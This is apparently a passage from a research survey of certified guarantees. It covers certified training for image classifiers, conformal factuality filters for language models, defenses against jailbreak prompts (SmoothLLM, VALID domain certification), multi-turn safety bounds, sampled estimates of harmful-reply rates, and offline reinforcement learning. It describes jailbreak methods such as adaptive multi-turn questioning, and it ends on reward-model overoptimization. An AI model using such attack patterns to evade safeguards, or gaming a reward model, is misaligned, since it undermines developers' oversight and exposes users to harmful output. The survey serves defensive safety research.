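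De Palma's *CC-Dist* trains the student so that the numbers entering its last layer stay close to the teacher's, even on attacked inputs, while an interval-based loss keeps the student easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, adding the teacher raised average clean accuracy over six repetitions from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. Both gains were larger than the statistical uncertainty. At the larger radius, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy hardly changed. On the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet with ε = 1/255, CC-Dist reached 28.6% clean accuracy, far below its teacher's 40.3%, and 14.1% certified accuracy.

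*AD-CERT*, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student to give an attacked image the same final probabilities that the teacher gives the original. If the teacher puts 90% on "cat" and 10% on "dog", the ideal gap between the student's scores for the two classes is ln 9, or about 2.2. Ordinary adversarial training treats the right answer as 100% certain, so it always rewards a larger gap. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the training problem smoother.

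They also tested both methods with the same teacher and settings on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-Dist 59.8%. But they had chosen those settings for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-Dist networks certify 64.4% with higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT. Most of the 5.4-point difference therefore seems to come from the setup. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy among the methods they compared, but Kaulen and colleagues' retuned MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 points more with almost the same clean accuracy and no teacher.

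### When training on bad cases raises accuracy

Certified training sometimes improves accuracy on inputs corrupted by something other than an attack. Mao and colleagues tested digit classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption, such as added stripes, that the networks had not seen in training. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some kinds and severely reduced it on others, such as changes in brightness. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, but they measured corrupted accuracy as a fraction of clean accuracy, which can make a weak classifier look better than it is. A network that kept all of its 54% clean accuracy would score higher on this measure than one that kept 70% of its 91% clean accuracy, even though the second would classify more corrupted images correctly (about 64%, compared with 54%).

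Clearer gains come from methods that look for bad cases without bounding them. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks on attacked ImageNet pictures and reused them for 12 other image datasets. Adversarial training against changes of length 3 lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from about 76% to 63%. Robust networks still generally did better than ordinary ones on the new datasets, whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or the whole network. But Xiaojun Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models May Not Transfer Better*, argue that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer, which they say depends on how strongly training restricts the functions a network can learn.

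AdvProp, the training method introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), also raised accuracy on the original task. It uses both clean and attacked images but keeps separate normalization statistics for each, because the two kinds of image produce different distributions inside the network. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its accuracy on a set of unusually difficult natural photographs by 7 points. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2021) later reported a gain of 1.8 points for a vision transformer, so the benefit was not confined to one kind of network.

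*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) takes the worst case over the network's weights instead of its inputs. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, aim to minimize

the maximum of L(w + e) over all changes e no longer than ρ,

where L is the training loss and w the weights. They estimate the worst change with one step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient, then update the weights using the gradient at that point. Each update needs two gradient calculations instead of one. For ResNet-152, a deeper image classifier, SAM reduced the error on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. The idea was that weights in a wide, flat valley of the loss should work better on new data.

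Later results weakened that explanation, suggesting that SAM's benefit does not come from getting close to the true worst case. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) found that SAM helps when it chooses a separate change for each small group of examples, but gives little or no improvement when it uses a single worst change for the whole training set, as the original formula describes. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that flatness does not predict accuracy well across modern networks.

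Adversarial training, AdvProp and SAM search for a bad case or guess at one. None of them computes an upper bound on the loss, so their gains are not evidence that soundness itself makes a classifier more accurate. SABR and MTL-IBP are evidence against this, since they improved on IBP by making the training loss unsound.

### Is the accuracy cost inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Thousands of weak features are mostly noise, each with a slight tilt of size η toward the correct class. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses them can be more accurate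 than one that uses only the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can reverse the tilt of all the weak features at once. The altered example then usually looks like a rare member of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. An accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features in such cases, so it gets the altered example wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, however much training data is used, any classifier with an error of δ on normal examples has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier that is right on 99% of normal examples is therefore right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of both.

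Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like this. Suppose any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest example is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r, because such a change leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. In CIFAR-10, they found that the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. So r can be about 0.1, more than three times the larger radius of 8/255, or 0.03. They conclude that accuracy is lost because training methods don't produce functions that are smooth enough near the data and also work well on new images.

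The two results are compatible because the classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' example, while Yang and colleagues assume that they are separated. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the loss of accuracy on images is avoidable, but they don't settle the matter. A gap between the images in a dataset doesn't prove a gap between all possible images. The nearest-example classifier also requires knowledge of where each class lies, and comparing raw pixels with a limited collection is a poor way to recognize new pictures, so a suitable function may exist without any practical way to learn it.

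Much of the accuracy lost in certified training is not due to robustness. Under attack at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 35.9% of images correctly and their MTL-IBP network, which had certified training, 36.0%. On clean images, the adversarially trained network classified 78.7% correctly and the MTL-IBP network 54.3%. Unless a stronger attack would show that the adversarially trained network is less robust than it looks, the further loss of 24 points comes from making the network's robustness provable, which Tsipras and colleagues' theorem does not address.

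No known theorem shows that this second loss is unavoidable either. Baader and colleagues' approximation theorem implies that if a continuous function separates the classes robustly, some network approximates that function and can be certified with IBP, though the network may be too large to build. Some images do seem hard for every current method. Of 10,000 handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found 452 on which none of six certified networks could be proved robust at ε = 0.3. There would have been almost none if the networks had failed independently. All six had the same design and were trained with interval bounds, so the cause may be the images themselves or something the methods have in common.

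## Tests of guarantees for language models

Image datasets come with correct labels, so researchers can count the pictures that a network provably classifies correctly. Open-ended answers from a language model have no such labels, so before researchers can prove a limit on how often a model gives false or harmful answers, they have to decide which prompts the limit covers, which answers count as false or harmful, and who judges them. Because verifiers can't yet handle a whole GPT-style model, researchers in most of this work run the model and examine its output.

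### Conformal factuality

*Conformal factuality*, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest is entirely true with a chosen probability. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, set out the procedure, which has five steps:

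1. Split each answer into separate claims. A sentence about where Paris is and when people founded it becomes two claims.
2. Give each claim an uncertainty score, based for example on the probabilities the model assigned to its words.
3. For each of n calibration answers, have a judge label every claim true or false, and record the lowest score of any false claim.
4. Sort the recorded scores from highest to lowest and take the k-th as the threshold, with k calculated as in split conformal prediction.
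5. Delete every claim in a new answer whose score is above the threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the 80th highest recorded score. By the usual conformal argument, there is an 80% chance that every false claim in a new answer scores above the threshold and is removed, leaving only true claims.

This standard is demanding because one remaining false claim makes the whole answer count as an error. Rubashevskii and colleagues applied the method to two small open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, which wrote about topics such as cities, books and historical events. With errors allowed in 20% of answers, the filter deleted about 84% of Mistral's claims and 83% of Gemma's. Mistral's answers went from about 23 claims to an average of 3.7, and Gemma's were left with an average of 4.6. If errors were independent, each claim in a 23-claim answer would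 need a 99% chance of being true for the whole answer to have an 80% chance of being free of errors. In a four-claim answer, each claim would need only a 95% chance.

Most of the deleted claims were true. The filter removed 82% of Mistral's true claims and 81% of Gemma's. The performance of a random ranking at finding false claims suggests that about 19% of Mistral's claims were false, so the filter must have removed roughly 94% of the false ones. It removed so many true claims because its uncertainty score often gives true and false claims similar values. If the score separated them perfectly, the same procedure could delete only false claims.

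### What the later versions recover

Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method adjusts the threshold to the prompt. A small network estimates from the prompt's wording what threshold similar prompts need, and the method divides every score by that estimate before calibrating. This made the error rate more even across topics. For Gemma, the average gap between a topic's coverage and the 80% target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. But the method recovered almost no content, with Gemma's answers keeping 4.8 claims instead of 4.6.

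Hittesdorf and colleagues tried to improve the score. They worked on mathematical reasoning, where a step counts as correct only if the steps it depends on are also correct and still present. Filtering with an earlier score, based on how often the model repeats a claim when asked again, removed up to 60% of true claims at error rates below 10%. In one solution with 12 correct steps, it kept none because the model had used a valid but uncommon technique that it rarely repeated. Filtering with the new score, which combines up to 30 features of each claim, kept nine. The weights for these features are learned by running a smooth approximation of the whole conformal procedure during training.

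On 202 competition problems, the trained score met its target at error rates of 5% to 8% and kept 60% to 105% more claims than the old one. The headline gain of 141% comes from an error rate of 3%, where the average number of claims kept rose from 0.73 to 1.76 out of 7.3. The researchers don't report meeting the target at that rate, though they came within half a percentage point. At 1% and 2%, the method rejected every claim. Without filtering, 81% of the solutions were entirely correct, so a user who accepted an error rate of 20% would need no filter.

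Deleting claims can also leave an argument with missing steps. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, therefore accept or reject whole answers. They score each answer by multiplying the confidence scores of its claims, so three claims at 0.9 each give 0.73. They accept only answers that score above a calibrated threshold. They draw 20 answers from the model and add the option "I don't know" with a starting weight of 0.1. If five of the 20 answers pass, the accepted answers have a total weight of 0.9 × 5/20 = 0.225 against 0.1 for abstaining, so the system abstains 31% of the time. If none pass, it always abstains.

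With Llama-3.3-70B, this method gave complete solutions to mathematical problems more often than filtering did at strict targets. On biographies, its answers were fuller than those from filtering, but it abstained so often that its overall usefulness score was lower. Abstaining also counts as correct under the guarantee, so a system that abstains on half of its prompts and makes an error in 30% of its answers has an error rate of only 15%.

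*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) makes the weaker guarantee that a set of sampled answers includes at least one correct answer. The user still has to work out which one is correct. As in Rubashevskii and colleagues' method, the threshold varies with the difficulty of the prompt. On trivia questions with a coverage target of 80%, coverage in the worse-covered of two groups was 65% with a single threshold and 76% with the varying one, and the average set grew from 1.4 to 1.7 answers. A variant that cuts the sets short averaged 1.2 answers but covered 76% of all questions, below its target.

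On school mathematics with a target of 95%, a single threshold kept an average of 4.7 of five sampled answers, so it filtered out very few. The shortened version of the new conformal method kept 2.4 and raised coverage in the worst group from 80% to 88%. But the best-scoring answer alone was correct 96% of the time overall and 87% in the worst group. The shortened version therefore gained about two points in that group by returning more than twice as many answers.

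### Smoothing prompts

Other guarantees concern prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. *SmoothLLM*, a 2023 defense, adapts randomized smoothing to text. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on every copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Its original certificate relied on the assumption that the adversarial part of a prompt always stops working once at least k of its characters change.

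Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it failed. As more characters changed, the success rate fell roughly exponentially but didn't reach zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that a prompt with at least k changed characters succeeds with a probability of at most ε. A single altered copy is then safe with probability at least

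(1 − ε) × (probability that at least k adversarial characters change).

In one example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them adversarial, and the defense makes copies of the prompt, changing 24 characters at random in each. In any copy, there is a 98% chance that at least six of the adversarial characters change. If the attack then still succeeds at most 5% of the time (ε = 5%), each copy is safe with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, and a majority of ten independent copies is safe more than 99.9% of the time. The defense runs the model ten times for every question.

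The weak point is ε, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate from known attacks. Their curves show success rates averaged over many adversarial prompts, but the formula requires a limit for each prompt. If 5% of adversarial prompts worked on every altered copy and the rest never did, the average would be 5%, but those prompts would always get past the vote, however many copies the defense made. The certificate also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, and it requires a larger k for hardier types of attack.

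### Domain certification

*VALID*, a 2025 method by Cornelius Emde and colleagues, gives a guarantee for every possible prompt without trying any of them. It aims to keep a model within one subject, such as medicine. It uses a small *guide* model, trained only on text about that subject, which assigns a probability G(y) to any response y without seeing the prompt. Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives response y to prompt x. VALID accepts a response of N tokens only if

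L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y),

where the developer chooses k. If the response fails this test, the system draws another, and after T failures it abstains.

If y fails the test for prompt x, the system never returns it. If y passes, each attempt produces it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) G(y). Over T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore guaranteed to be at most 2^(kN) T G(y), whatever the prompt.

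Suppose k is 3 and a response has 20 tokens, so 2^(kN) is 2⁶⁰. If an off-topic response has a guide probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the system returns it with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰ per attempt, about one in a trillion. An attacker who raises L(y|x) to 2⁻²⁰ gains nothing, because the response then fails the test. A medical response with L = 2⁻²⁰ and G = 2⁻⁷⁰ passes.

VALID changes the system instead of testing it, so the earlier argument that a black-box tester must try every string doesn't apply. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the size of the main model. But it limits the probability of each response separately. If an off-topic answer had a trillion wordings, each with a limit of one in a trillion, the limits would add up to about 1 and rule out almost nothing.

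The original guide also rejects many good answers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, measured this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers 72.5% of a set of medical questions correctly. They counted an answer only if it was correct and accepted. The columns show two limits on the probability of any one forbidden response.

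| Guide | Limit of 10⁻⁵ | Limit of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Original VALID guide | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained model, tuned to give off-topic text low probability | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Pretrained model with a classifier's score in place of G | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The derivation doesn't require G to be a probability, so G can be any positive score. The improved guides start from a pretrained model with a billion parameters and train on off-topic examples as well as medical ones. Running the guide on each response adds little computation. On off-topic answers from real chats unlike the training data, the original guide had to reject more than half of all valid medical answers to give a meaningful limit, while the two improved guides had to reject fewer than 20%.

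Checking whether an answer is on topic is easier than checking whether it is correct. When the researchers generated convincing but false medical answers, the original guide ranked a true answer above a false one 80% of the time, and the classifier 92%.

### Bounds over several turns

A safety guarantee for one reply weakens quickly over a conversation. If each reply is safe with a probability of at least 95%, whatever came before, the probability that all replies are safe is at least 60% over ten replies (0.95¹⁰) and 36% over 20. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by sorting conversations into clusters and bounding the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving to another. In the paper's example, the worst reply is safe with a probability of 90%, so the simple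 bound over 20 turns is 12%. If 17 turns stay within a cluster at 98% and three move between clusters at 70%, the bound doubles to 24%.

The table gives their bounds for three models, with the share of conversations that stayed safe under a known multi-turn attack in brackets.

| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% (78%) | 32% (62%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% (74%) | 28% (58%) |
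| Llama 2 7B | 36% (55%) | 13% (38%) |

For Llama 2, the bound falls to 2% at 20 turns. Even at five turns, the best bound allows 45% of conversations to go wrong. Computing the bounds for one open model takes about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

The theorem covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message, so it doesn't apply to the attack in the table. It also requires the worst case over every conversation state and every allowed message, but Liu and colleagues estimate its quantities from 100 samples per cluster, which can easily miss the worst case. The models stayed safe more often than the bounds require, but they probably would have done so even if the bounds were somewhat too high, because the tests didn't search for the worst case either.

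### Estimating the probability of harm

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, replaced the worst-case bound with an estimate of how often random conversations produce dangerous information. They took 68 harmful goals from a standard benchmark, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime, and prepared 100 related questions for each. They defined several methods for randomly sampling conversations from these questions. For each goal and sampling method, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply.

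The table shows the median lower and upper bounds for two of these distributions. The first draws questions independently and adds known jailbreak text to some of them. In the second, each question depends on whether the model refused the previous one.

| Model | Weapons, independent | Weapons, adaptive | Cybercrime, independent | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82% | 21–49% | 72–94% | 54–81% |
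| Mistral Large | 55–82% | 45–74% | 65–89% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–49% | 15–40% | 37–66% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3–21% | 10–34% | 9–31% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–11% | 0.1–11% | 3–21% | 20–47% |

A high lower limit on the rate of harmful replies is strong evidence of danger. If at least 72% of conversations of some kind produce harmful replies, the model is unsafe for anyone who can hold such conversations, however it behaves elsewhere. A low lower limit doesn't show that a model is safe. Claude's lower limit of 0.1% comes from one harmful conversation in 50, and the same data are compatible with a rate of 11%. Evidence of safety has to come from the upper limit, which would be 7% even if none of the 50 conversations were harmful, and would apply only to conversations drawn in the same way.

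Wang and colleagues argue that fixed tests underestimate risk. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit of the confidence interval was more than five percentage points above the success rate of single questions in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution. It was that far above the success rate of fixed five-question conversations in only 22 of them. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from testing conversations instead of single questions. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, random sampling provides a confidence interval for a stated distribution.

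### Models as judges

Each of these statistical guarantees applies to the judge's verdicts. Suppose a conformal filter leaves four claims per answer and the judge wrongly approves 2% of them. If the filter limits the share of answers with an error the judge detects to 20%, the share with any error can be as high as 20% + 4 × 2% = 28%. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the same judge labels them.

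Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label claims and compared its labels with people's on 40 of them. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a true claim false, which makes the filter delete too much but doesn't let false claims through. But 40 claims are too few to rule out the dangerous mistake of approving false claims. Even if all 40 had been false and GPT-4o had rejected every one, its rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

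Liu and colleagues found that changing the judge can move a bound and a test result in opposite directions. For Llama 2 over five turns, replacing a keyword-list judge with a neural classifier lowered the bound from 36% to 33% and raised the measured safety against simple character changes from 66% to 70%.

High estimates of harm stay high even if the judge makes moderate errors. If a judge wrongly reports harm in a share f of harmless conversations, a lower limit of L on the reported rate implies a true rate of at least (L − f)/(1 − f). With f at 5%, DeepSeek-R1's lower limit for cybercrime falls only from 72% to 71%, while Claude's lower limit for weapons falls from 0.1% to zero. If the judge instead misses a fifth of harmful conversations, Claude's upper limit rises from 11% to 13%.

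These corrections work only if the judge's error rates stay the same in use. The judge may err more often on unfamiliar prompts, or after developers train a model to satisfy it. The calibration data would then no longer represent the answers users receive. People can replace the judge where accuracy matters most, since conformal methods need only hundreds of labeled answers for moderate error rates. Hittesdorf and colleagues had two people with strong mathematical backgrounds check the steps in all 202 competition solutions.

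### Do the certificates match real threats?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate proves that small changes to an input won't change the answer, but not that the answer is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label would receive a certificate for every input. An attacker may have altered the input before the system certified it, so a certificate can protect the wrong answer. They add that attackers can use certificates to decide where to search, and that a company that trusts certificates may neglect other defenses.

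This objection can be partly answered. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε, and the system certifies the input it receives at a radius larger than ε. The original input lies within that radius, so the attack did not change the system's answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker's limit is known. In research on image classifiers, certified accuracy also counts only correct answers, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores badly.

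The reply depends on knowing ε, which is much harder for language models because people can rewrite a whole prompt and aren't limited to five character edits. A useless model that refuses every request can also earn a safety certificate, because it never gives a harmful answer. Researchers therefore need to report usefulness alongside the guarantee, as Zhang and colleagues do with medical questions.

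### Changing the prompts

Like the coverage of the MRI tool described earlier, a conformal filter's error rate depends on the mix of cases. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold for Gemma on eight topics together, with a target of 80% of filtered answers containing no false claim. The result was 65% on artworks and 88% on movies. Their adaptive method brought these figures to 81% and 80%, but it learned from examples of both topics and has no guarantee for an unfamiliar one.

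The harm estimates shift in the same way. For cybercrime, moving from independent to adaptive questions raises Claude's lower limit from 3% to 20% and lowers DeepSeek-R1's from 72% to 54%. After such a change, the original finding remains valid because the dangerous conversations are still possible, but an upper limit may not hold because the new prompts may be worse.

VALID's limit holds for every prompt because the guide does not take the prompt as input. For the same reason, the guide can't detect when an answer doesn't fit the question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer when someone asks how often to file taxes but a bad one when they ask how often to shower.

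## Experiments with pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and reward models

Filters and guide models restrict what a trained language model may return, so at best they leave its abilities unchanged. Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning changes what a system learns, and pessimistic learners often score higher than others. It is the strongest candidate for a conservative method that raises capability. But most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, and few of the successful algorithms compute a proven lower bound.

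### Two ways to lower a value estimate

A *Q-function* estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a state. Offline learners usually represent it with a neural network. They train the network so that each estimate matches the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the policy's next action. That action may not appear in the records.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to this training. The penalty is α times the difference between the average Q-value of the policy's actions and the average Q-value of the recorded actions. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a in some state, and D(a) the share of the records for that state that contain it. If the network can represent any function, each update lowers the action's value by

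α(π(a)/D(a) − 1).

Suppose 90% of the records contain action A and 10% contain action B, while the policy chooses each half the time. CQL's update lowers B's value by 4α and raises A's by 0.44α, so the policy's average value falls by 1.78α. This average reduction equals α times the *χ² divergence* between the policy and the records, a measure of distance that is zero only when the policy copies the recorded behavior. CQL can therefore overestimate the value of a common action while still underestimating the policy's average value, and Kumar and colleagues' main theorem covers only that average. They also prove a bound for every action, using a version of CQL that never raises values, but that bound is looser.

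The theorem requires α to be large enough to outweigh sampling noise. How large depends on constants that developers rarely know, so they tune α instead. If the policy exactly copies the records, the average reduction is zero and no α is large enough. The proof also assumes an exact representation of the Q-function, although Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear functions and to an idealized kind of neural network. With an ordinary deep network and a hand-tuned α, CQL is a heuristic that the theorem does not cover.

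*Clipped double Q-learning* (2018) trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them, so the rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement. If both networks are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the lower estimate is 0.56 too low on average. With ten such networks, the lowest estimate is 1.54 too low on average. The rule does not guarantee a lower bound, because the lower estimate can still be too high if all the networks overrate an action, as the five networks did with an untried action.

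In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. On several datasets of human demonstrations, it was the only method they tested that beat *behavioral cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions. Later comparisons mostly use D4RL, a set of benchmarks on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On nine of its tasks, in which simulated robots learn to run or hop, the published average scores are 50.4 for behavioral cloning and 78.3 for CQL.

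### Adjusting the caution to the data

CQL uses the same penalty weight α in every state, regardless of how many examples of that state the dataset contains. Two algorithms from 2026 are designed to apply pessimism more selectively.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unrecorded actions. IQL values a state by an *expectile* of its recorded actions' values, a kind of average that gives weight τ to deviations above it and 1 − τ to deviations below. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, the expectile is 10τ, which is 5 when τ is 0.5 and 9 when τ is 0.9. IQL uses the same τ in every state, whereas UNIQ lowers τ in states where several value networks disagree and also subtracts κ times their disagreement when it values the next state.

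Disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so UNIQ divides it by a conformal threshold. The scores behind this threshold measure the difference between the value of a held-out state and the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A conformal guarantee on these scores does not limit the error in the values themselves. If each step discounts the future by 1% and every value is 100 too high, the difference changes by only 1. Upadhyay therefore describes the threshold as a scale factor, not a guarantee for each state.

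UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine tasks, and IQL averaged 81.6. UNIQ scored higher than IQL on all nine, and its largest gain was 8.1 points on one of the hopping tasks. The UNIQ figures are averages of three training runs, while the IQL figures come from earlier publications.

The tests of UNIQ's separate parts are harder to interpret. On one hopping task, a single run of the full method scored 59.3, but the average of three runs that apparently include it was 101.6. The other two runs would have to average about 123, higher than any score in the comparison, so the two sets of results probably used different procedures. In single runs on four tasks, the full method averaged 59.4. Two versions with κ set to 0 and apparently identical settings averaged 57.7 and 56.1, and their scores on one task differed by almost eight points. Random variation could therefore explain the whole benefit of subtracting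 κ times the disagreement. Removing the conformal scaling had a larger effect, lowering the average to 45.2.

In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) change which actions the learner evaluates. They average two Q-networks' estimates and subtract half the difference between them, which gives the lower of the two, known as the clipped estimate. Before each update, they move the policy's proposed action a short distance in the direction that raises this estimate fastest. The learner then tends to evaluate actions on which the networks agree.

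They added this step to two existing methods. TD3+BC penalizes a policy for departing from the recorded actions, and diffusion Q-learning represents the policy with a diffusion model, a type of network also used to generate images. The table gives total scores over ten training runs.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | With auxiliary policy | Diffusion Q-learning | With auxiliary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine running and hopping tasks | 677.5 | 703.3 | 791.2 | 811.2 |
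| Two robotic-hand tasks | 9.9 | 124.6 | 130.1 | 139.3 |
| Six maze tasks | 163.8 | 425.6 | 417.7 | 478.2 |

The very large gains are over TD3+BC, in cases where TD3+BC had almost completely failed. Gains over diffusion Q-learning, a stronger baseline, range from 2.5% to 14.5%.

More accurate value estimates did not always produce a better policy. Overestimation matters most when it changes which action has the highest estimated value. In one running task, the auxiliary policy cut TD3+BC's average error in estimated value from 133 to 17, but its score fell from 48.3 to 46.4. In a large maze, the error fell from 111 to 64 and the score rose from 0.2 to 65.2.

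### Controlling overestimation without a penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether offline learners need pessimism. Their first example has two slot machines, one that pays out half the time and one that never appears in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always plays the first machine and earns an average of 0.5 per round. Their learner instead considers many possible payout rates for the second machine and plans to try it after deployment. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, always playing the better machine would earn an average of 0.625 per round, and a learner with 100 rounds can get fairly close to that.

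The NEUBAY algorithm applies this idea to robots. It trains 100 models of how the environment responds to actions, picks one at random for each simulated episode, and trains a policy that has a memory to do well on average across them. The memory lets the policy infer after deployment which model fits best.

NEUBAY still has to control overestimation, which it does with long imagined episodes. The learner adds up the predicted rewards over H imagined steps and uses its Q-function to estimate the rewards after that. If rewards count 1% less with each step, the Q-function's estimate has 95% of its full weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Errors in the Q-function therefore matter much less in long episodes, but errors in the models matter more.

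NEUBAY is also cautious in that it ends an imagined episode once the models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data. Lowering this threshold to the level that 90% of the records stay below ended episodes earlier and cut the average score on 12 running and hopping tasks from 80.1 to 22.5, because severe overestimation returned. So maximizing unprotected estimates fails, as the theory of pessimism predicts, but a penalty is only one way to prevent this.

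The table compares the methods by their average score over the nine running and hopping tasks. EDAC takes the lowest estimate from a large group of Q-networks that it trains to differ from one another. VIPO penalizes inconsistent value estimates.

| Method | Main form of caution | Average score | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Imitates the records | 50.4 | Upadhyay |
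| TD3+BC with auxiliary policy | Penalty for leaving the records, clipped estimates | 78.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CQL | Penalty on the policy's Q-values | 78.3 | Upadhyay |
| UNIQ | Varies with disagreement | 85.2 | Upadhyay |
| Diffusion Q-learning with auxiliary policy | Clipped estimates | 90.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| EDAC | Lowest of many estimates | 92.9 | Upadhyay |
| NEUBAY | No penalty, long imagined episodes | 96.2 | Ni and colleagues |
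| VIPO | Penalty for inconsistent values | 100.8 | Ni and colleagues |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the three works report scores of 60.9, 86.3 and 95.1 for CQL on the same hopping task. Overall, the best pessimistic method slightly outperforms the best method without a penalty, and both do far better than imitation. CQL ranks near the bottom, although it has the most direct theorem about lower bounds of any method here.

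The gap between NEUBAY and pessimistic methods is wider on other datasets. On nine tasks with narrower data, the best pessimistic method averaged 73.3 and NEUBAY averaged 64.7. On the mazes, the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment averaged 64.9 and NEUBAY averaged 28.8. NEUBAY had the best average on 7 of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of those 7.

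### How optimizing a reward model backfires

The same problem arises when developers train language models to score well on a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring people's preferences precisely enough would have taken too many ratings, so they replaced human judges with one large reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on these labels, and optimized a language model against the proxies.

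As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the model was still being rewarded for a higher proxy score. This is *reward overoptimization*. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 7.4. By a divergence of 55, it has fallen back to its starting level.

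Training methods that adjust the language model directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

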